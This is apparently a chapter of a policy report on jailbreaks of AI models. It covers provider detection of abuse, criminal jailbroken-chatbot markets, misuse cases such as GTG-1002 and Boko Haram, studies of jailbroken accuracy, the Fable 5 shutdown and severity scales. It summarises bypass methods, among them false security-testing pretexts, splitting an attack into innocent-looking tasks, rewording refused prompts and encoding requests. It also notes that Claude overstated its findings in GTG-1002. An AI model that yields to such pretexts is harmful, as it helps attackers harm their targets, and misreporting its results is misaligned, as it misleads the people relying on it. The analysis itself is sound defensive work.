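Strict vendor rules favour large contractors. A company with a security department can supply managed computers, background checks and audit records, while a freelancer who evaluates models from home may not be able to. Providers would then lose some outside testers, possibly including some who are good at finding weaknesses.

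### Detecting unusual use

Providers also look for accounts that behave strangely. Anthropic says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognise distillation, and tools to detect coordination across many accounts. For example, shared payment methods, identical patterns and synchronised timing revealed DeepSeek's accounts. Anthropic also passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, so if an operation moves to another provider, that provider may already recognise it.

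Detection is difficult because most customers are honest. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It will flag 90 fraudulent accounts and 999 honest ones. If the provider closes every flagged account, about 92% of the accounts it closes will be honest. If it investigates each one first, it needs many more staff, and resellers have time to open replacements.

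A detector that compares accounts with one another can do better than this, because honest customers seldom share a credit card with hundreds of strangers, though some share one with dozens of colleagues or classmates. Resellers have also posed as students, researchers and new companies, so genuine ones now face more checks. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

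Monitoring can also reveal a great deal about individuals. Anthropic's September report described a user of Moonshot's chatbot who asked whether a man tracked by hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Anthropic judged the user likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. It also found working credentials for a Russian government database in traffic from DeepSeek. Those users did not know that Anthropic could see their messages. Anthropic reasonably blames the companies that forwarded the messages, but it could report such details only because a person or system had examined the contents closely.

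Businesses with confidential data have asked for less exposure. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, combining automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain the customer's data. This protects customers from a later leak of their conversations, but it presumably also leaves Anthropic with less to examine if it learns weeks afterwards that a thief had been using a customer's key.

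## What bypassed models have been used for

The damage from bypassing a safeguard depends on what the person then does with the model and how much of it they could have done anyway. Most of the evidence about how people use bypassed models comes from AI companies, which can examine only the requests that reach their own servers.

### The criminal market

Within months of ChatGPT's release, sellers on underground forums were advertising chatbots that would write malware and phishing emails without refusing. Lin, Liao and colleagues searched nine such forums and marketplaces for listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023 (*Malla*, 2024). They found 25 advertisements for 14 of these services and obtained working samples of nine.

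Several services turned out to be mainstream models sold under a new name. The seller typically set up a website or a chat page that passed customers' requests to an OpenAI model, sometimes with a jailbreak added. At least one service appeared to run on an altered version of Llama 2.

| Service in 2023 | Advertised price | What the researchers got |
|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak |
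| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | An older OpenAI model |
| WolfGPT | $150 | An older OpenAI model |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Nothing, after paying |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Nothing, after paying |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Nothing, after paying |

WormGPT was the most notorious of these. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments made to its cryptocurrency addresses in less than two months. Some buyers complained that they had paid and received nothing, so although the revenue is good evidence that people wanted a criminal chatbot, it is poor evidence that they got one.

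Of the services that worked, two wrote malicious code that compiled and that antivirus scanners missed, but most were bad at building phishing sites. The researchers also found 198 free equivalents on two ordinary websites that host chatbots. Of these, 184 could produce malicious code, but only 31 could produce a usable phishing page. Lin and colleagues point out that the paid services cost less than conventional malware, which could sell for $399. However, subscribers still have to get the chatbot to write the malware, whereas conventional malware is sold as a finished program.

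Sellers who depend on somebody else's model can lose access to it at any time. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the services stopped working. By March, only four of the nine services the researchers had sampled were still running. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so counting advertisements overstates the supply.

The subscription service that resells jailbroken access to Grok still uses the same business model, and Storm-2139 ran a version of it with stolen keys. *Threat Zone 2026*, by the security company BI.ZONE, draws on more than 7,400 posts about AI in underground forums and Telegram channels. Jailbreaks, models without refusals and tools for automating attacks are among the main topics. That is a lot of interest, but one seller can post the same offer many times, and some sellers may deliver nothing, as in 2023. Someone would have to repeat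 Lin and colleagues' test purchases to learn how many of today's services work.

### The counterfactual test

A bypass matters only as far as it gives somebody uplift, so each case needs a comparison with what the same person could have done using the best alternative. Suppose a gang attacks *n* targets in a month and gets into a share *p* of them. Using 1 for the month with the bypassed model and 0 for the same month without it, the uplift is

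*n*₁*p*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀

If a gang could attack 10 targets by hand and break into 20% of them, it would get into two. With a jailbroken model, it might attack 50 and break into 10%, or five. The jailbreak would then have caused three extra break-ins, even though each attack was less likely to work. But if the gang would have broken into four with an altered open-weight model, the jailbreak caused only one extra break-in.

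The use of bypassed models for weapons is harder to assess because, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues, knowledge of how to build a weapon has rarely been the only obstacle. Attackers also need materials, organisation and the desire to kill indiscriminately, and a group that depends on local people for recruits and money has reason to avoid such killing. An accurate answer about a pathogen may be no use to someone without a laboratory, but it could be enough for someone who already has everything else.

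### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

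The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. This worked long enough to launch the campaign, but Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. It investigated for ten days and closed accounts as it found them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

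Claude did a large share of the work, but the group could presumably have done much of it with more staff, since it relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools and Anthropic describes it as well resourced. Claude probably helped mainly by saving time and labour. Some of the labour saved went into checking Claude's findings, which it often overstated. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

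Anthropic had the requests sent to Claude, so its account of what Claude did is strong evidence. Outsiders have less evidence for the rest of the account, because the company named no victims and published no technical indicators that other investigators could look for. Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out similar attacks. That may be true, but this operation isn't evidence for it because a well-resourced group carried it out.

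Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives somewhat better evidence. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Attackers in the same collective used an AI key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks.

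Anthropic argues that cases like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts, so its affiliates may not have been beginners. A politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims is a better example of this, if Anthropic is right about how much help he would otherwise have needed.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in this period. Fable had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and criminals could still use older Claude models with lighter safeguards. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether attackers failed, didn't try or went undetected.

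### Russian-speaking operators

The security company Trend Micro investigated a Russian-speaking fraudster, "bandcampro", who used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini. According to Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026), he distributed malware, ran pump-and-dump investment schemes, and impersonated an American veteran. He also ran a Telegram channel with more than 17,000 followers. Trend Micro's researchers called him "low-skilled" and said that his only real cost was stolen API keys.

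This case comes closer to the counterfactual test than GTG-1002 does because bandcampro had worked mostly by hand from 2021 to 2025. The researchers could compare his work before and after he started relying on AI, and they thought he was now doing work that had required a team. But the number of followers doesn't show how many people he defrauded, and an altered open-weight model might have written much of the same material.

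OpenAI (2025) reported a more ordinary kind of misuse that October. It had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were trying to develop malware, including programs that steal passwords and features that help malware avoid detection. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. A single operator appeared to manage several of the accounts. Because much of this work resembles normal programming, a good deal of it may not require a jailbreak.

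Anthropic's September report also describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports that link the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. When security software recognised the operator's malware, AI agents altered and retested it until the software no longer recognised it. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to detect a new tool, and this process could take away most of that time. Anthropic's account doesn't mention a jailbreak, so it is better evidence of what the models can do for an attacker than of how well their safeguards work.

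### Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 57 face-to-face sessions. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her report, titled *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* according to ADF Magazine. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026.

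Former members told Juelich that both of the group's main factions had set up specialist AI units. These units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on services including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they sent questions to commanders or the unit and received answers, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

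Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State, who wanted to plan attacks, taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak the models. Members of one faction described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one with 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. When a model refused a request, trained users reworded it, asked the trainers for help or switched accounts. The community that shares jailbreaks on Discord uses much the same methods.

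The former members said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and identify captured equipment. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, but learned with AI's help that 20 fighters were sometimes enough.

Juelich didn't measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled attacks the group couldn't otherwise have carried out. The group might have learned the same tactics from an experienced commander. She found that AI skills reached the group by the same routes as weapons skills, so the foreign trainers could probably have supplied some of the advice. But a model is still available after the trainers go home, and can answer new questions every day.

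The interviews are also recollections, and a former fighter may credit AI with an improvement that had other causes. They are strong evidence that an armed group organised itself to get round safeguards and thought the effort worthwhile. But the training sessions date from 2023 to 2025, and Juelich didn't test whether the same methods still work, so the interviews are weaker evidence about current safeguards.

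Tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism suggest that AI safeguards still have some gaps. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at West Point, reported in July that almost a third of AI models' answers in the pilot gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity. ASIS International, a security industry association, says models refused 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases in Tech Against Terrorism's tests. These figures don't measure what a terrorist could do with the answers. ASIS also quotes a New York Times report that analysts and US officials thought AI unlikely to transform terrorism overnight.

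### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

A jailbreak may get a useless answer. Researchers have trouble checking this directly because judging a bomb design takes expertise and they can't test one. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues instead used harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke the models, and counted how many answers were right. In one version they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's normal safeguards would make it refuse them.

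They defined the *jailbreak tax* as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses:

(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers a jailbreak obtains. Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that normally got about 94% of school maths problems right got only about 8% right, a 91% drop, under a jailbreak in which another AI model repeatedly rewrites the request. Claude's accuracy fell by up to 26%. Larger Llama models did no better than small ones, and jailbreaks that succeeded more often didn't necessarily give better or worse answers.

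The finding about larger models no longer holds for the Claude models tested in 2026. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on all five sets of science questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

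The two studies may disagree because they used different jailbreaks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study encoded the request, and a more capable model is better at decoding it. Greater ability would help less with a jailbreak that distorts the question itself.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method from the UK institute, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. It also got between 92% and 100% of a set of only 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. The classifiers therefore caught at most two requests on any model. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less useful, a conclusion Anthropic had no commercial reason to want.

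The researchers' figures may slightly overstate how well the jailbreaks work. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, to avoid underestimating a determined attacker. But a real attacker who doesn't already know the right answers can't tell which way of asking works best.

Jailbreaks may still make models worse at long tasks. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance on multi-step tasks by an average of 40%. The GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreaks apparently had no such effect, and an attacker with several jailbreaks to choose from will presumably use the one that reduces performance least. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak caused the false reports in the GTG-1002 case, since models make things up for honest users too.

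### The misuse that providers can't see

Each provider's report leaves out misuse of other companies' models and of open-weight models run on private computers. Nikolić and colleagues found that further training could remove refusals with little effect on accuracy, so an altered model needn't be much worse than the original.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes criminals moving from public forums to models without safeguards, which they run on their own machines. Flashpoint sells access to intelligence on closed criminal groups, so it benefits if customers believe this, but the move would make sense for anyone whose accounts have been shut down.

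*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed the largest published set of cases from one provider, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones less in technical skill than in how they organise the AI's work. The analysis covers only people Anthropic caught, and an operation that sends thousands of requests, as GTG-1002 did, is easier to notice than somebody who asks for help with one program and leaves.

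The total depends on two fractions that nobody knows. If a provider catches a share *d* of the misuse on its own service, and that service accounts for a share *s* of all misuse, then *x* known cases imply a total of

*x* ÷ (*d* × *s*)

If a provider detects 50% of the misuse on its models, and those models account for 20% of all misuse, 100 known cases imply a total of 1,000. If the total stayed the same but the provider's share fell to 10% because criminals had switched to open-weight models, the provider would find only 50 cases and might think that its safeguards had halved the problem. One person may also have several accounts, as the operator in OpenAI's case did, so a count of banned accounts can overstate the number of offenders while missing most of the misuse.

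Investigators who work for victims can see some of what providers miss. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) combines evidence from Gemini with cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and reports that attackers have begun to use AI on an industrial scale. But a victim usually has only the finished malware or phishing email, which may contain no sign of the model that produced it. Even when investigators can tell that AI was involved, they can't tell from an email's text whether its author jailbroke a hosted model, altered an open-weight one or made a request that looked harmless, such as for a polite message about an unpaid invoice.

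## Rating a jailbreak's severity, and the Fable 5 shutdown

A developer who receives a report of a new jailbreak has to judge how dangerous it is before anyone has misused it, but investigators can estimate uplift from a misuse case only afterwards. In June 2026 the US government treated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor, and users lost access to the model for 18 days.

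### From launch to shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs Fable 5's first week, mostly from unnamed sources. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said it had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and that officials hadn't objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share a report that its researchers had jailbroken Fable. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but Axios doesn't say what they reported.

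Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain, according to an Anthropic source. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that placed both models under export controls. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

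Anthropic already blocked foreign adversaries from using the models. The letter extended the ban to citizens of allied countries and to foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Because the company couldn't check nationality in real time, it had to block all users.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Some vetted organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before the public could use Fable again.

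### What Amazon's researchers found

Neither Amazon's report nor the government's letter appears to be public, so the most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. Anthropic says the researchers used prompts that got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. It says many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart.

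The argument is strong if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic doesn't say how much guidance it gave the weaker models. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than confirming one after somebody has pointed to the right file, so a fair test would have to give every model the same starting point.

Outside opinion mostly supports Anthropic, although much of it reached the public through Anthropic or with its help. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's own testing centre, tested the safeguards used before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI didn't find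 a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but that doesn't show what Amazon's narrower technique could do.

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. This suggests that the government approached Amazon, but Axios' sources say Amazon initiated the contact.

Although Anthropic thought the jailbreak was harmless, it trained a new classifier to stop it. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a persistent user would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts:

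1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 50%

Long before then, Anthropic could notice and close an account that kept triggering the classifier. A more serious limitation is that the figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and jailbreakers have often made a blocked prompt work again by rewording it.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many. The fix therefore inconvenienced programmers, although in Anthropic's view the problem it addressed had done no harm.

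### Why the government acted

Officials explained the decision only anonymously. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't exceed the level set by Mythos. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

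These reasons have more to do with the model's full abilities and the company's conduct than with what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. The two sides could have agreed on every fact in the report and still disagreed about what to do. Anthropic was judging what this jailbreak had unblocked, while officials seem to have worried about what the next one might unblock. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about this jailbreak but little evidence about the next one, because the weaker models don't have Mythos's abilities.

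A harmless jailbreak can still be evidence of a gap in the safeguards. How worrying it is depends on where the gap is.

### A breach of the safety margin, or something worse

Suppose, as an illustration, that a classifier rates the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and that Anthropic considers only requests above 70 truly harmful. To miss fewer of those, it blocks everything above 40. The requests between 40 and 70 are the safety margin. A jailbreak makes the classifier underrate a request, with different consequences depending on the request:

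- If a request that deserves a 50 gets through, the jailbreak has breached the safety margin, and the user has an answer that was probably harmless.
- If one kind of request that deserves a 90 gets through, the jailbreak is narrow but harmful.
- If almost any request gets through, whatever rating it deserves, the jailbreak is universal.

Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June in a "minor" category, which covers breaches of the safety margin and sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

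The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit this description if weaker models really could find them. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic counts exploit development as high-risk work that Fable should block completely, while the safety margin overlaps mostly with low-risk work. The demonstration therefore looks more like the product of a narrow jailbreak when judged by the type of task, but it looks harmless in terms of what an attacker gained, because every other model Anthropic tested could write the exploit too.

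The line for finding vulnerabilities has a similar problem. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not those that only Fable can. A classifier has to decide whether to allow a search before anybody knows what the model will find, so it will sometimes block a search for a simple bug or allow one that turns up a serious flaw.

Anthropic also used the word "jailbreak" inconsistently. It told SecurityWeek, in response to a separate claim about Fable 5, that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. Amazon's finding wouldn't count under that definition, but it was a minor jailbreak under the one Anthropic used on 30 June. AI Frontiers called the finding an "alleged narrow" jailbreak.

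### What a severity score should measure

Software companies share a standard for rating how bad a flaw is, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). After the shutdown, Anthropic complained that AI had no equivalent, so developers couldn't agree on which jailbreaks to fix first and governments couldn't agree on when to step in. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues from the security industry's experience that if nobody can fully solve a problem, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first.

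Success rate, the most obvious measure of a jailbreak, can be misleading. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that people who develop jailbreaks often greatly exaggerate how effective they are. Many papers claimed success rates near 100%, but each team could choose its own test questions and grading method.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs bug bounties for AI, describes a broader score out of ten:

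score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

*V* is the share of AI vendors whose models the technique affects, and *M* is the share of models it affects. *R* is the share of harmful subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers, or roughly how well they deliver what the attacker wanted. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 if it affects three vendors out of five and seven models out of ten, can be adapted to two subjects out of three, and has 80% fidelity.

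This is useful for comparing techniques, and other people can check it by running the same tests. But the formula leaves out what the attacker could have done without the jailbreak. A technique that worked on every model and subject with perfect fidelity would score ten even if a library book contained the same answers, while one that unblocked a single extraordinary ability on one model would score poorly.

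### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft scale, which it published in July 2026 for cybersecurity jailbreaks, starts from uplift. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
- Breadth is the number of targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
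- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has kept confidential, scores 0.

The grader adds the scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, a critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low one.

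Adding scores may seem a strange way to build a scale on which each level multiplies the seriousness. It makes sense if the axes represent things that multiply. The expected harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much it adds to each attack, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how often an attacker can make it work, and how many attackers have it:

harm ≈ gain × breadth × ease × reach

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

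log(harm) ≈ log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(reach)

Anthropic doesn't give this derivation, although it describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". The total can mislead unless one point represents about the same multiple on every axis. For example, two jailbreaks get the same total if one scores 3 for capability gain and the other scores 1 but is a point higher on each of two other axes, and it is far from clear that they are equally dangerous.

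The approach also fails when a jailbreak adds no capability. The harm from such a jailbreak should be zero, however easy it is to use, but points from the other axes would still raise the total. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule that if capability gain is 0, the grader stops and records CJS-0.

By Anthropic's account, that rule would make Amazon's finding CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same work. If the weaker models had needed much more help than Fable and a grader therefore gave 1 instead of 0 for capability gain, the other axes would also count and could raise the rating a lot. Moussouris said the researchers had asked ordinary questions, so the technique might score highly for ease of use and discoverability. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic published the scale and the disputed jailbreak of its own model scores zero on it, which is a reason to check Anthropic's measurements.

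### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, widely used software that records what a program does. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how a rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly, because the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of computers that nobody knew how to protect. If someone jailbroke a model today and got it to find the same flaw, the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

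The baseline has moved. If *c* is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and *b*(*t*) is what the same attacker could do at time *t* with the best alternative, the gain is

*g*(*t*) = *c* − *b*(*t*)

or zero if the alternative is at least as good. A fixed jailbreak on a fixed model keeps the same *c*, while *b* tends to rise as other tools improve. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones at hacking by the four to seven months that AISI estimated, a jailbreak of the best closed model could lose most of its capability gain within a year even if nobody fixed it. Ratings can also rise. A technique that scored 0 on an old model might score 4 if it also worked on a much more capable successor.

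A rating therefore needs a date, and somebody has to revisit it. A falling baseline score doesn't mean that the danger has passed. Log4Shell became less useful to attackers partly because many companies installed the fix. But a published recipe for a pathogen would remain dangerous, even though a jailbreak that repeated it would add nothing, because no software update could protect people from the disease. Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, where fixes are at least possible.

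### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a shared scale in November 2026, which also covers only cybersecurity. Its four factors closely match those Kumari describes in Anthropic's draft, but the scoring differs. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum scores each component from 0 to 3 and uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating.

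| | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How much it applies to | Breadth | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Effort needed to find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| How the scores combine | Total of the four, which a grader may raise but not lower | Capability gain limits how low or high the rating can go |

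The ceiling prevents a common and easy jailbreak from getting an alarming score when it gives attackers little. The floor prevents a jailbreak that unblocks something extraordinary from getting a low score just because it is difficult to use. Using a ceiling and floor seems better than simply adding up the factors, since the other factors only matter if the attacker gains something. But it also puts even more weight on the factor that is hardest to measure. The Forum plans to test the scale on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026.

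### Who chooses the baseline

Before these events, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had called this difficulty, the "baselining challenge", an open question and suggested that companies might need to agree on common practices.

One difficulty is deciding whether the baseline should include other companies' jailbroken models. Suppose two companies release equally capable models and the same technique works on both. Each company could say that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because an attacker could simply use the other model. Both jailbreaks would then score 0, although fixing both would take the ability away from attackers. FAR.AI cheaply found universal jailbreaks of both Grok and Gemini, so this could plausibly happen. A better rule might leave out any alternative that its developer could still fix, but then a company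 would get a worse score for a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new for now.

A jailbreak's rating also depends on which attacker the grader has in mind, because Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with the tools an attacker already has, such as vulnerability scanners. A model that explains how to use a scanner may help a beginner a great deal but give an expert nothing new. The draft gives the top scores to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, so a grader could underrate one that helps thousands of beginners do something modest.

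The US government is developing its own tests, and outsiders may not be able to see them. Federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring what leading models can do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, reports that the White House discussed a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. The framework asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

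The columnist defends the secrecy because early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could be strategically valuable. That is a fair reason to keep some results secret, but if the government also keeps its baseline secret, developers can't know in advance which jailbreaks officials will consider serious, and outsiders can't tell whether an official rating is right. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the vetting would also leave out cheaper AI software. Attackers would often turn to cheaper models as the alternative, so the government would need to test those separately to know the baseline. CAISI has tested some of them, including Kimi K3.

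### Who assigns the score

For now, a developer usually grades the severity of jailbreaks of its own models. According to the AI Frontiers article, whose authors include FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, developers listen to people who report jailbreaks, but they dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, so an unknown researcher presumably has less influence than FAR.AI does.

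Developers benefit from low scores, but the people who report jailbreaks may want high ones, because a serious finding brings money or attention. A score from either group is weaker evidence than one an outsider can reproduce. Anthropic has since opened a programme for outside reports, but that doesn't settle who should grade them.

The Forum is a non-profit supported by the industry. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* names six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Having the Forum as judge should make it harder to bias the scale towards one side of the Fable dispute, because both sides were represented in it. But the members share an interest in avoiding sudden shutdowns, and xAI, whose Grok had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's comparison, isn't among them.

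Grading also takes time. Anthropic told officials during the June dispute that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had done, but it spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and others. Nobody could have done that work in the 90 minutes the government reportedly allowed. In a similar emergency, officials would probably have to act on a provisional score, and they might still want to restrict a model with Mythos's abilities even if the score was low.

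### Combining low-rated findings

Both scales rate one jailbreak at a time, but an attacker can use several. Suppose an attack has six steps, and six narrow jailbreaks each unblock a different one. Each jailbreak would score low on breadth, and perhaps on capability gain too, since existing tools may already do any single step. Someone with all six could get the model to carry out the whole attack, and might save weeks of work. The GTG-1002 group got much of its benefit from Claude by having it combine ordinary tools quickly.

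Adding up the ratings doesn't solve this. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, six CJS-1 findings add up to less than one CJS-3. But the complete attack they form might be CJS-4, because the last piece is far more useful to an attacker who already has the other five.

Anthropic's draft partly allows for this. A grader may raise the level when a jailbreak links with other unfixed findings and the combined risk is materially worse. But the grader first has to notice the connection, which quickly gets harder as findings accumulate. Twenty unfixed findings make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Findings scored 0 are especially easy to overlook, because the grader stops assessing them at the first axis.

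A developer could instead give skilled testers every unfixed finding at once and grade whatever they achieve as a single jailbreak. This would take more work than filling in a form, and the developer would have to repeat it as new reports arrived. The source who accused Anthropic of dismissing Amazon's finding as isolated may have been thinking of the risk that findings could be combined, but neither Axios nor Anthropic describes anyone combining that technique with another.

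## Reporting, rewarding and fixing jailbreaks

Before a developer can fix a jailbreak, the finder has to report it, which requires somewhere to send the report and some confidence that a person will read it. The developer then has to reproduce the jailbreak, decide how serious it is and change the safeguards. The finder can safely publish only after that, and some developers' terms don't allow publication even then.

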